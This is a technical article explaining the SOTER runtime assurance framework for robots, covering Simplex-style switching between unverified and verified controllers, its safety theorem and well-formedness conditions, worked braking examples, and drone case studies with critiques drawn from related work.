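# The SOTER runtime assurance framework for robots with learned controllers

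## Background: runtime assurance, the P language and the VeHICaL project

SOTER is a programming framework for robots whose software contains parts that nobody has proved safe. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and SRI International published it in 2018 and 2019. It uses runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system as it operates and intervening before it breaks a safety rule. A robot running SOTER normally uses a fast controller, which may be a neural network or a third-party product. When the robot nears danger, a monitor switches to a slower controller that engineers have verified, then switches back once the robot is well clear.

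A controller is the program that turns a robot's position and goal into motor commands. To verify one, engineers prove mathematically that it keeps to a rule in every situation that their model of the robot covers. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a neural network, or for a commercial component whose inner workings the buyer does not know, and robot builders increasingly depend on both. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes two trials that illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a drone flew repeatedly round four waypoints under the controller that comes with PX4, an open-source autopilot. That controller optimises for time, so the drone overshot at high speed and some of its paths ran into obstacles. In the second, a controller that the researchers had designed from data followed a figure of eight closely on some passes but strayed dangerously on others. Both controllers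 were usable for most of the mission, so an engineer has to either give up a good deal of performance by banning them or accept a few bad manoeuvres.

### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance often uses the Simplex architecture, for which Desai and colleagues cite Lui Sha's 2001 *IEEE Software* article, "Using simplicity to control complexity". The architecture combines a high-performance but unverified advanced controller with a slower safe controller. Engineers have proved that the safe controller keeps the robot within a region of safe operation. A verified monitor, called the decision module, samples the robot's state at a fixed period, Δ, and checks whether the robot could break the safety rule before the next sample. If it could, the decision module puts the safe controller in charge.

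With this design, engineers do not have to prove that the advanced controller is safe, which would be the hardest proof. They can treat that controller as a black box because the safety argument rests on the safe controller and the decision module. Well before SOTER, engineers had applied the idea to avionics, mobile robots and other computer-controlled machines. One avionics case study concerned a baseline controller for landing an F-16 automatically.

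Desai and colleagues saw three gaps in this earlier work. First, most projects protected one untrusted component or put a single monitor around the entire system. A drone's software has layers: a mission program picks the next place to visit, a motion planner computes a series of waypoints that leads there, and a library of "motion primitives" turns each leg into low-level commands. A single monitor for all of these layers needs a safe controller that can replace the whole stack, and Desai and colleagues considered such a controller difficult or infeasible to design and verify. Second, earlier projects offered little programming-language support, so each team had to work out the timing of its controllers and the messages between them, on which any proof of safety depends. Third, existing designs had no principled rule for returning control to the advanced controller. Without one, a robot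 that switches to the safe controller once may finish its mission at that controller's pace.

The complaint about single monitors needs some qualification. Desai and colleagues' own survey of related work mentions a study of runtime assurance at several levels of an unmanned aircraft's software, and a component-based version of Simplex from 2017. SOTER's main novelty is arguably that it gives programmers a language for protecting several components, with a compiler that generates the monitors. SOTER is also not the only framework that can switch back to the advanced controller. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) credits Phan and colleagues with a later, alternative method for doing this.

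### The P language

The upper layers of a robot's software raise a different problem from flight control because they react to events, such as a new task or a low battery, that arrive in no fixed order. A program that handles one order correctly can fail in another. The P language, which Desai, Gupta and colleagues present in *P* (2013), is designed for such programs. A programmer writes a system as state machines that send each other events, and can then run the code and test the same code as a model.

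*Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, by Desai, Qadeer and Seshia, explains P through the example of a client and a server. In its initial state, the client creates the server. It then moves to a second state, where it sends the server a request event carrying some data and waits for a response event. When the response arrives, the client computes the next value to send and re-enters the second state. When the server receives a request, it consults a helper machine and sends back the result. Every machine has a queue for incoming events. The sender places an event in the receiver's queue and then continues its own work.

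Two machines that run side by side and each take ten independent steps can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways, and a bug may appear in only a few of them. An ordinary test run exercises one ordering. P's test engine controls the scheduling and tries different orderings systematically, along with any choices the programmer has deliberately left open. When it finds an error, it reports the sequence of choices that led to it, so the programmer can reproduce the failure.

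The programmer defines most errors by writing specification machines, which observe events and check a rule. In the client-server example, one machine checks that the identifying numbers on successive requests always increase, and another does the same for responses. By default, P also checks that no machine receives an event it cannot handle in its current state. A programmer may tell a machine to defer certain events, and a further check looks for events that it could defer forever.

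Exploring every ordering of events in a large system still takes too much computation, so P lets programmers test its parts separately. They can link the client to an abstract server, a much simpler machine that answers each request with a random response. If the client behaves correctly whatever the abstract server sends, it will also behave correctly with the real one, provided the real server never does anything its abstract version could not. P can test that condition too, by checking that every visible sequence of events from the real module is also possible for the abstract one. In the example, four small tests replace one large test. Two check the client and the server against abstractions, and two check the abstractions themselves.

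Programmers use the same method for code that they cannot analyse, such as a neural network or a third-party planner. They write an abstract machine that describes what the component should do, and test the rest of the program against it. The proviso is much harder to establish here, because a discrete model of a learned controller or of the physical world is only approximate. Desai and colleagues accept in their overview that verification against such models helps to find errors quickly but cannot fully assure behaviour in operation.

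P came out of driver development at Microsoft. According to the 2013 paper, Microsoft used P for the core of the USB device driver stack in Windows 8, and the new driver was more reliable and performed better than its predecessor, which did not use P. The later overview refers to USB 3.0 drivers in Windows 8.1 and Windows Phone, and says P helped detect hundreds of race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events) and "Heisenbugs" (errors that tend to vanish when a programmer looks for them) early. These are the designers' own assessments, although shipping P inside Windows is a serious test. Microsoft used P for more drivers in later versions of Windows, and P's designers moved on to fault-tolerant distributed systems and then to robots.

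### DRONA and the assumptions behind a test

*DRONA* (Desai, Saha and colleagues, 2017) applied P to teams of robots. It extended the language so that programmers could describe a workspace, and made the compiled C code run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), the open-source platform that most robot developers use. Its main example was a fleet of drones that deliver mail in a city. Each drone requests the others' routes before planning its own, and allows for slight differences between the drones' clocks.

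The test engine found a race condition in this exchange: a robot could plan its route around another robot's old route and collide with that robot. The engine found the bug in a few seconds, after two hours of random simulation had failed to reproduce it. With a budget of ten hours, the engine could cover every possible execution only to a depth of 100 steps in eight of the nine configurations the team tried, and to 78 steps in the ninth, which had eight robots on a 32 by 32 grid.

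DRONA's results also depended on two assumptions about things outside P. The team assumed that the robot manufacturer's software was correct, and their planner's routes were collision-free only if every robot followed its announced route on time. They listed runtime monitoring as future work.

The same year, *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* (Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, 2017) joined P's test engine, which does a kind of systematic search called model checking, to monitors that run during flight. The position paper *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* (2014) had already called for a single technology that combined the two methods. The Berkeley team's contribution was to identify the particular assumptions that a drone's software makes and turn them into something a monitor could measure.

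During testing, a command to fly to some point is a single step: the drone is in one place, and then it is in another. A real drone has momentum and noisy sensors, and it drifts. The planner's claim that a route misses every obstacle therefore holds only if the drone stays close to the straight line between waypoints. Desai and colleagues wrote this assumption as a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for properties of quantities that change over time:

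goto(q_g, t, ε) := tube((q_i, q_g), ε) U[0,t] close(q_g, ε)

Here q_i is the starting point, q_g is the goal and U stands for "until". The drone must stay within ε of the line from start to goal until it comes within ε of the goal, and it must get there within time t. The planner only has to keep the tube of radius ε around the line clear of obstacles.

Choosing ε involves a trade-off, since a wide tube rules out routes the drone could safely fly and a narrow one is easy to leave. Desai and colleagues fitted both ε and t by linear regression to more than 1,000 trajectories, using the length and direction of each leg as inputs. When they tried the fitted limits on 50 trajectories along a tilted figure of eight, two violated them. A test that assumed these limits held would have proved nothing about collisions in those two flights. The team called the limits tight but not sound, and gave this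 as their reason for monitoring them in flight.

Their monitor computes how much margin remains before a violation and treats a shrinking margin as a warning. In one simulated patrol, it detected that the drone had broken the safety rule by coming within half a metre of an obstacle. The test engine was poorly suited to finding that kind of violation, but within a few minutes it found that the high-level software would let the drone take off with a low battery. Simulation never exposed this fault because the simulator always started with a full battery.

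However, detecting a violation does not prevent it. The 2017 paper suggests that a warning could alert an operator or trigger corrective action, but it offers no proof that the action would come in time or work. SOTER addresses this with a verified controller and a proved rule for when it must take over. The Drona project's website lists P, DRONA, the 2017 monitoring paper and both versions of SOTER as related papers.

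### SOTER's own language, and where P comes in

The 2018 and 2019 version of SOTER has its own language. Its programs consist of nodes, which are processes that run at fixed intervals, and topics, which are named message channels. A node reads messages from the topics it subscribes to, computes a result and publishes it on other topics. In the paper's example, a node for motion primitives runs every 10 milliseconds, reads the drone's position and target waypoint, and publishes a control action. The pattern is similar to that of ROS. In P, by contrast, a machine with an empty queue does nothing until an event arrives. SOTER's safety argument depends on the fixed intervals because they limit the time before each controller and monitor runs again.

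To protect a node, the programmer declares a runtime assurance module that names the advanced controller, the safe controller, the period Δ and two functions that check the robot's state. One function detects when danger is close enough to require the safe controller, and the other detects when the robot is safe enough to return to the advanced controller. The compiler generates the decision module from this declaration and translates the whole program into C. A small runtime library then runs the nodes on schedule. In the experiments, the library used ordinary operating-system timers. The team left deployment on a real-time operating system, which is built to meet deadlines, for later.

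SOTER uses P at the testing stage. Its compiler produces a second version of the program for a test engine that Desai and colleagues built on P and DRONA. The engine explores only the execution orders that the nodes' fixed periods allow, and abstract nodes again replace third-party components.

Shivakumar and colleagues changed this arrangement in their 2020 version for ROS. The motion planner, the plan executor and the decision modules are all state machines written in P, while the controllers are external C++ functions that a programmer can replace without changing the rest. The P compiler translates the state machines into C++, which standard tools build into ROS programs. Their paper describes SOTER in general as a framework that implements robot software in P, but that description fits the 2020 version much better than the original.

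### The VeHICaL project

VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems), which helped fund SOTER, covers the broader subject of machines that operate together with people. The US National Science Foundation funded it with a "Frontier" award of $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, a co-author of SOTER, led the project. The original team also included Ruzena Bajcsy, Thomas Griffiths, Shankar Sastry and Claire Tomlin at Berkeley, Richard Murray at Caltech and Cynthia Sturton at the University of North Carolina. Their fields ranged from control theory to cognitive science and computer security.

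The award record, Seshia (2018), in *CPS*, sets out four thrusts:

- formal models of systems that people and machines control together;
- computational methods for learning, verification and control;
- the design and validation of sensors and human-machine interfaces;
- trials on semi-autonomous vehicles, both cars and drones.

The record lists August 2021 as the end date, but *VeHICaL*, a later summary slide by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, lists August 2023.

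The project hoped to verify the whole arrangement between operator and machine, including the logic that switches control between them or lets them share it. In *VeHICaL*, their 2018 overview, Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues show a human operator and an autonomous controller both feeding into a "mixed-initiative supervisor", with a question mark over the command that reaches the vehicle. They list sharing control effectively among the major unsolved problems. Part of the difficulty is that people have their own idea of what is safe. In one VeHICaL study, McPherson and colleagues modelled how people who supervise robots judge the danger from obstacles, and found that a safe set, perhaps more conservative than the robot's own, may well explain their reasoning. When robots used the supervisor's safe set to steer, people had less cause to believe wrongly that the robot had missed an obstacle.

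SOTER covers only a small part of this programme, because it switches between two programs without involving a person in the decision. The SOTER paper lists VeHICaL among its funders, along with the TerraSwarm Research Center, two programmes of the US defence research agency DARPA, two further National Science Foundation grants, Berkeley Deep Drive and Toyota. The DRONA paper and the 2017 monitoring paper do not list VeHICaL as a funder. SOTER is also connected to VeHICaL through its drone's safe controller, which came from FaSTrack, a motion-planning tool whose paper appears among the publications in VeHICaL's award record. *CPS*, a 2019 project talk by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, presents SOTER as one of two results that bridge the gap between models and the real world. The later summary slide adds a topic that SOTER had left aside, the learning and monitoring of operational design domains,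 which are the conditions under which a component such as a neural network can be relied on.

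## The safety guarantee and the conditions it rests on

SOTER's safety proof covers one runtime assurance module at a time. Desai and colleagues define a module as six items:

(N_ac, N_sc, N_dm, Δ, φ_safe, φ_safer)

N_ac is the node for the advanced controller, N_sc is the node for the safe controller, and N_dm is the node for the decision module, which has period Δ. The safe set, φ_safe, contains all safe states. The safer set, φ_safer, is the subset of φ_safe from which control may return to the advanced controller.

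The switching rule depends on reachable sets. Reach(s, \*, t) is the set of all states the robot could get to within time t from state s if its controller could output anything at all. Reach(s, N_sc, t) is the same set with the safe controller in charge. Every Δ, the decision module reads the current state s and applies this rule:

- If the safe controller is in charge and s is in φ_safer, the advanced controller takes over.
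- If the advanced controller is in charge and Reach(s, \*, 2Δ) is not wholly inside φ_safe, the safe controller takes over.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

Every module starts with the safe controller in charge.

### A robot and a wall

An invented example, not taken from SOTER's experiments, illustrates the rule. A robot is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and stopping exactly at the wall counts as safe.

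The safe set must contain only states from which the robot can still stop before the wall. Braking from speed v takes v²/4 metres, so a workable safe set is d ≥ v²/4, where d is the distance to the wall. A robot half a metre away at 2 m/s is outside this set even though it has not hit the wall, because it needs a full metre to stop.

The decision module has to assume that the advanced controller may accelerate towards the wall for the whole of 2Δ. The robot would then cover 2Δv + 4Δ² metres, reach a speed of v + 4Δ, and still need room to brake. The switch therefore comes at

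d = v²/4 + 4Δv + 8Δ²

With Δ = 0.1 s, this distance is v²/4 + 0.4v + 0.08, or 1.88 m at 2 m/s. With Δ = 0.5 s, it is 7 m at the same speed, of which 1 m is braking distance and 6 m is due to the longer interval between checks.

The look-ahead is 2Δ because two delays can add up. Suppose the decision module looked only Δ ahead, with Δ = 0.1 s. At 2 m/s, it would leave the advanced controller in charge until the robot was 1.42 m from the wall. By the next check, the robot could be 1.21 m away and moving at 2.2 m/s, and its braking distance at that speed is exactly 1.21 m. The decision module would switch to the safe controller, but that controller runs on its own schedule and might not issue a command for another 0.1 s. The motors would follow the advanced controller's last command until then, so braking would start too late and the robot would hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

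With a look-ahead of 2Δ, the robot starts 1.88 m away in the worst case. It is 1.67 m away at the next check and 1.44 m away when the safe controller first acts. At that point it is moving at 2.4 m/s and needs the full 1.44 m to stop.

### The conditions for a well-formed module

Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets five conditions. Here δ stands for a node's period and O for the topics it publishes on.

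- P1a (timing): δ(N_dm) = Δ, δ(N_ac) ≤ Δ and δ(N_sc) ≤ Δ. The decision module runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often.
- P1b (outputs): O(N_ac) = O(N_sc). Both controllers publish on the same topics, so either can replace the other.
- P2a (safety): Reach(φ_safe, N_sc, ∞) ⊆ φ_safe. From any state in the safe set, the safe controller keeps the robot in the safe set for ever.
- P2b (liveness): for every s in φ_safe there is a time T such that, for all s′ in Reach(s, N_sc, T), Reach(s′, N_sc, Δ) ⊆ φ_safer. The safe controller eventually brings the robot into the safer set and holds it there for at least Δ, long enough for a check to find it there.
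- P3 (safe return): Reach(φ_safer, \*, 2Δ) ⊆ φ_safe. From the safer set, no controller can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The formula for P2b contains a slip. The paper defines Reach over the whole interval from 0 to T, which includes the starting state, so the formula as written would require the safe and safer sets to be almost the same. The paper's explanation in words makes clear that P2b concerns the states after time T.

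In the wall example, defining the safe set as "has not hit the wall" fails P2a, but defining it as d ≥ v²/4 meets it. A safe controller that only brakes meets P2a but can fail P2b. If it starts braking at the edge of the safe set, the robot stops right at the wall, but a stationary robot is in the safer set only if it is at least 8Δ² away, which is 8 cm for Δ = 0.1 s and 2 m for Δ = 0.5 s. The robot would stay at the wall, safe but unable to do its job, so the safe controller must also back away.

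Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show the reason for P2a with a three-state system. One step of the untrusted controller leads to a state that is still safe, but from which both controllers crash. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because the example can always be extended with more states before the crash. Switching must instead keep the system in a recoverable set, from which the safe controller can always avoid a crash. Desai and colleagues describe the safe set of SOTER's own drone as the region that no obstacle occupies. If that set specifies only positions, it fails P2a for the same reason as "has not hit the wall". The proof applies only if the set also limits the drone's speed.

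Desai and colleagues write that the compiler checks whether a module is well-formed, but they treat how to check P2 and P3 as outside the paper's scope. A compiler can check P1a and P1b from the declaration. The other conditions depend on the robot's physics, and the SOTER team analyzed them with existing tools, FaSTrack and the Level Set Toolbox. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) later presented automated checks of sampling and recovery that correspond to SOTER's safety and liveness requirements.

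### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 concerns an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout a run:

(mode = SC and s ∈ φ_safe) or (mode = AC and Reach(s, \*, Δ) ⊆ φ_safe)

The invariant is that either the safe controller is in charge and the robot is in the safe set, or the advanced controller is in charge and nothing it does could take the robot out of the safe set within time Δ. By the theorem, if a well-formed module starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, every state it reaches also satisfies it, so the robot never leaves the safe set.

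The proof goes from one check to the next and considers everything the decision module can do:

- The safe controller stays in charge. P2a keeps the robot in the safe set.
- The safe controller hands over to the advanced controller. The robot is in the safer set, so by P3 it cannot leave the safe set for 2Δ. The next check comes after Δ, and until then at least Δ of that allowance remains.
- The advanced controller stays in charge. The look-ahead has just established the same allowance of 2Δ, so the same reasoning applies.
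- The advanced controller hands over to the safe controller. The look-ahead has failed, so the proof uses the invariant from the moment before the check, when the robot still had Δ to spare. The safe controller runs within that time, by P1a, and from then on P2a applies.

Desai and colleagues note that safety does not depend on P2b, which guarantees that the advanced controller gets control back.

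The advanced controller can stay a black box as long as its outputs belong to a known set of possible actions, so engineers can retrain or replace it without a new proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a monitor that tests proposed actions one at a time can lose this property. If the monitor wrongly passes a dangerous action 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a controller that submits ten dangerous actions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. SOTER's look-ahead covers all possible actions at once, so repeated proposals don't increase the risk.

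Miller and colleagues classify SOTER as safe but not optimal, and show that protecting a recoverable set can rule out safe uses of the advanced controller.

### Deadlines, sensors and physics

In SOTER's formal model, every node runs exactly on schedule and finishes instantly. P1a limits the periods that a programmer may declare, but it does not ensure that the operating system keeps to them. If the safe controller in the wall example starts one period late, the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. Missed deadlines caused crashes in SOTER's own simulations.

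In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) timed the decision module of a wheeled robot with a Simplex architecture. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period. But the worst case was nearly 150 times the average, and the team calls for a formal timing analysis.

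The proof also relies on Desai and colleagues' assumption that the estimate of the robot's state is accurate within bounds. Their switching rule takes a single state and does not visibly account for those bounds, so an engineer has to add them. If the wall robot's position could be wrong by 0.1 m and its speed by 0.1 m/s, then at 2 m/s it would have to switch at about 2.12 m from the wall instead of 1.88 m.

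This works while the errors are small. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for cases where sensors can barely distinguish two states and an action is safe in only one of them:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

α bounds the probability that the monitor approves an unsafe action in the dangerous state, β is the probability that it refuses the safe action in the harmless state, and δ measures how well the sensors tell the two states apart. If the sensors cannot distinguish them at all, δ is zero, and a monitor that approves an unsafe action at most 1% of the time in the dangerous state must refuse the safe action at least 99% of the time in the harmless one. No decision module can resolve this ambiguity during operation, but engineers can rule out the dangerous state at design time or use only actions that are safe in both states.

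The weakest assumption is probably that the model describes the robot's physics correctly. If a wet floor cuts the wall robot's braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot can still collide at 1.2 m/s even if it switches at exactly the right moment. Desai and colleagues kept their case study simple in this respect, with fixed obstacles at known positions and no wind.

Jäger and colleagues measured how far a robot strays from its path when the model used in the safety analysis is wrong. The robot had to stay within 1 m of the path while the researchers injected steering faults. Its decision module predicted where the advanced controller's next command would lead, and switched away from that controller if no safe controller could recover from there. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one 50-millisecond step ahead kept the deviation to at most 0.98 m across 4,000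 runs. On the physical robot, the same look-ahead allowed maximum deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 m. Looking ten steps ahead still allowed a deviation of 1.11 m in one configuration, while looking fifteen steps ahead kept every test below 0.69 m.

These figures show how much a proven safety guarantee can weaken on a real robot, though they do not transfer directly to SOTER, which considers every possible action and not just the one proposed. The team found its longer look-ahead by trial and error, which restored safety in the tests but not the proof. It proposes to include wheel slip and motor delays in the offline analysis instead.

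In the 2020 version of SOTER, Shivakumar and colleagues use Δ to count waypoints, and their decision module checks whether any of the next Δ waypoints in the current plan is dangerous. When they raised Δ from one to two, their simulated drone stayed further from the walls. The check is quick and simple, but it assumes that the advanced controller will follow its plan, an assumption the original look-ahead was designed to avoid.

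### Rapid switching

P3 matters mainly for safety. In the cycle when control returns to the advanced controller, the switching rule skips the look-ahead, so safety depends on P3 instead. Desai and colleagues present P3 as a safeguard against oscillation, because it keeps the advanced controller in control for some time after each return. It adds little protection against oscillation, because the time it guarantees is one period and the decision module acts only once per period anyway.

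In their drone experiments, the SOTER team used the largest safer set that P3 allows, which contains every state from which the drone cannot leave the safe set within 2Δ, whatever the controller does. The safe controller takes over at the edge of this same set, so an advanced controller that keeps pushing towards an obstacle could lose control again at the next check. In the wall example with Δ = 0.1 s, the advanced controller can regain control of a stationary robot 8 cm from the wall, but a single period of acceleration is enough to trigger the next switch. To guarantee the advanced controller a full second of control, the safer set would have to exclude stationary robots less than 2.42 m from the wall.

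Desai and colleagues recognise the trade-off. A small Δ and a large safer set give the advanced controller more time in charge but make rapid switching more likely, and they leave both choices to the programmer. Other designs deal with oscillation directly:

- Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, return control only when the advanced controller is likely to keep it for several steps. They could have guaranteed those steps, but that might have left the safe controller in charge for longer than they wanted.
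- *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a minimum time under the safe controller, so that the robot settles before control returns.
- *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that a Simplex system can alternate between its controllers without end, and uses a counter as one way to rule this out.

The problem does not arise on every robot. Jäger and colleagues tried three sizes of return region in simulation and found that size had no systematic effect on how well the robot kept to its path.

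### When nobody can verify the safe controller

The guarantee requires a safe controller that meets P2a. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call the usual assumption of a verified safe controller and correct switching logic "very strong", and criticise many Simplex papers for overlooking the work involved. Proving safety for unlimited time is hard because approximation errors accumulate in a reachability analysis. Their method verifies the safe controller for an initial region and enlarges that region during operation. Where the safe controller is not enough, the method tries to find a short sequence of commands that leads back to the verified region.

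Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Their decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe.
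3. The decision module simulates the sequence, or computes its reachable set if the model includes uncertainty.
4. If the sequence is permanently safe, the decision module stores it and carries out its first command, which is the one the advanced controller wanted. Otherwise it carries out the next command from the old sequence.

A sequence of commands is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits during the sequence and while the last command repeats forever. For the wall robot, a suitable sequence is the proposed command, then full braking, then standing still. Checking this sequence can be less cautious than SOTER's rule because it considers the actual command. If the advanced controller proposes to coast at 2 m/s for 0.1 s, the robot needs 1.2 m of room, compared with 1.88 m under SOTER.

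By the safety theorem, a system that starts with a permanently safe sequence stays safe whatever the two controllers output, as long as the decision module accepts only permanently safe sequences. The proof is by induction, since the decision module only replaces one permanently safe sequence with another. A second theorem gives conditions under which the system always carries out the advanced controller's command: the controller's commands must always leave a way to recover, the backup controller must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept that sequence.

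Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on two simulated systems. In one, 12 robots on a circle crossed to the opposite side and had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. The decision module rejected the proposed commands ten times, and the closest any two robots came was 1.724 units. For seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor error or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds or less.

The other system used F-16 aircraft, with neural networks for collision avoidance as the backup controller. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, two of them came within 175 feet of each other when the networks ran alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but Black-Box Simplex interfered less with the aircraft's routes. It kept them 1,600 feet apart, compared with 5,342 feet for the networks alone. With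 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the minimum separation was 1,500.5 feet.

In the F-16 experiments, the simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose a command every two seconds. A laptop that simulated 15 aircraft one after another could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight in each step, which may be too short to show that a large group has separated permanently. A late check does not make the system unsafe, because the aircraft continue the stored sequence, but it takes control away from the advanced controller.

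Miller and colleagues consider Black-Box Simplex safe only if the backup controller can recover from every safe state. That condition seems too strict for the design as Mehmood and colleagues define it, because the decision module must reject any sequence that is not permanently safe, including one that leads to a state beyond recovery. The theorem still depends on an accurate model, a correct decision module that runs on time and a safe sequence at the start. Engineers must also find endings that stay safe indefinitely, such as stopping or landing. Black-Box Simplex therefore answers the objection about the safe controller, but its guarantee would fail on the wet floor, as SOTER's does.

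## Several protected components on one robot: the drone and ground robot experiments

A drone can crash because its planner chose a bad route, because its flight controller strayed from a good one, or because its battery ran out. SOTER gives each of these risks its own runtime assurance module. Engineers prove each module safe separately, so they also need to know whether the guarantees still hold when the modules run together.

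### Theorem 4.1

Desai and colleagues call a set of modules composable if no node belongs to two modules and no two modules publish on the same topic, though modules may read the same topics. By Theorem 4.1, if every module in a composable set is well-formed, the whole system maintains all of their invariants at once.

The proof takes a few lines and relies on a standard result about interacting processes. Each module's guarantee must hold whatever the rest of the system does. Adding a second module only restricts what the rest of the system can do, and the second module cannot overwrite the first one's commands because their outputs are separate. Both guarantees therefore still hold when the modules run together.

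Desai and colleagues define a well-formed module in a "completely non-deterministic context", so its guarantees must hold whatever the other components publish. This is a severe requirement. A flight controller would have to avoid obstacles even if the planner gave it a target inside a house. A landing routine could not meet the requirement at all, because it would have to land the drone before the battery ran out even if the flight controller did not follow its commands.

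The theorem also holds in more restricted surroundings, but then someone has to prove that the other modules respect the restrictions. Desai and colleagues mention a component-based Simplex design that does this with assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component requires from its neighbouring components and what it provides in return. A SOTER module declaration cannot include such a contract.

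### The surveillance drone

The main case study is a drone that patrols a city and visits a series of surveillance points. Besides leaving out wind and moving obstacles, Desai and colleagues trusted the drone's state estimates. They protected three parts of its software:

| Module | Advanced controller | Safe controller | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | A third-party planner with injected bugs | A safe planner, which the paper does not describe | The planned route misses every obstacle |
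| Battery | A node that passes the current route on unchanged | A certified planner that lands the drone | The drone never runs out of charge in flight |
| Motion control | The PX4 autopilot's motion primitives | A controller built with FaSTrack | The drone stays close to its route and hits nothing |

The modules form a chain. The planner produces a route, the battery module either forwards it or replaces it with a landing, and the motion module turns the result into motor commands. Each module therefore has its own output, as Theorem 4.1 requires.

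FaSTrack, which Herbert and colleagues published in 2017, uses a simple model of the robot for fast planning and a detailed one with realistic dynamics. It computes in advance the furthest the detailed model can stray from the simple one, and produces a controller that keeps the robot within that distance. The robot cannot hit an obstacle if every obstacle is further than that from the planned route. Because this guarantee depends on the planner keeping the route far enough from obstacles, Desai and colleagues split the rule against collisions into one rule for the planner and one for motion control.

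To determine when to switch to the safe controller, the team used the Level Set Toolbox to compute the states from which the drone could hit an obstacle within 2Δ. Their sample code runs the advanced controller every 10 milliseconds and gives the safe controller a period of 60 and the decision module a period (Δ) of 150. If those are also milliseconds, the look-ahead is 0.3 seconds, in which a drone at 5 m/s covers 1.5 m.

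On one plotted mission, the safe controller took over at two places and steered the drone back towards the safer set. At a third place, the drone left its reference route but stayed clear of obstacles, so the decision module kept PX4 in control. The team's 2017 monitor, by contrast, checked the drone's distance from the planned line.

The planner came from the Open Motion Planning Library and used RRT\*, an algorithm that grows a tree of random paths and reconnects it when it finds a shorter one. The team altered the code so that some routes ran through obstacles, and put a runtime assurance module around the planner. They do not report how many faulty routes the planner produced or how many the module caught.

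This module is also hard to reconcile with SOTER's switching rule. An unverified planner could publish a route through a wall at its next step. If such a route counts as a violation as soon as it appears, a look-ahead that considers every possible output will always find a violation, and the unverified planner will never get control. An engineer could check each route before the drone uses it, or treat a bad route as a violation only once the drone nears the unsafe part. Either would work, but each needs a safety argument that the paper does not state.

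### The battery rule

The battery module's safe set is b > 0, where b is the remaining charge. Its safer set is b > 85%. The decision module orders a landing when

b − cost\* < T_max

T_max is the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches, and cost\* is the most charge any sequence of commands could use in 2Δ. Desai and colleagues gave this module a longer Δ than the motion module because a battery drains slowly relative to the drone's motion.

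Suppose that landing takes up to 12% of the charge, the drone uses at most 0.1% per second, and Δ is 10 seconds. Then cost\* is 2%, and the drone must land when its charge falls below 14%. If the charge is exactly 14% at one check, the mission continues. By the next check the charge could be 13%, and the decision module switches to the landing planner. The planner may need another 10 seconds to respond, which would leave 12%, just enough to land. If Δ were 60 seconds, cost\* would be 12% and the drone would have to land when its charge fell below 24%.

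The stated safe set, b > 0, does not meet P2a, the condition that the safe controller can keep the robot in the safe set forever. A drone at its maximum height with 1% charge is in this set, but the landing planner cannot land it before the battery runs out. Desai and colleagues nevertheless call the module well-formed. If their decision module had applied the general switching rule literally to b > 0, it would have started the landing only when the charge fell to about 2%, although the landing needed 12%.

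The design works because of the T_max term. In effect, the rule protects a smaller set, in which a drone in the air has enough charge to land from where it is and a drone on the ground has a charge above zero. This set can meet P2a because the charge needed to finish a landing falls as the drone descends. "At least 12%" would not work as the safe set, since a drone that starts to land with 12% immediately drops below it.

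Even the corrected set depends on the motion module landing the drone within the charge allowed. The module's own rule covers only obstacles, so a drone could hover in one place until its battery died without breaking it. If the module's safe controller has to steer around a building during the descent, T_max must also cover the detour.

P2b, which guarantees that the advanced controller eventually regains control, fails unless the battery is recharged after the landing. This does not endanger the drone, but a drone switched on with 60% charge would stay on the ground because the safe controller starts in control. Once the drone has taken off with more than 85%, it can keep flying down to 14%. The gap between these two thresholds is so wide that this module cannot switch rapidly back and forth as the motion module can.

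### Speed

Desai and colleagues timed the drone on a route through four waypoints. The advanced controller alone took 10 seconds on average but could collide with obstacles. The drone took 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone. SOTER took 40% longer than the advanced controller but avoided most of the delay that the safe controller would have caused. The team does not report the number of runs, the spread of the times, or whether the drone was real or simulated.

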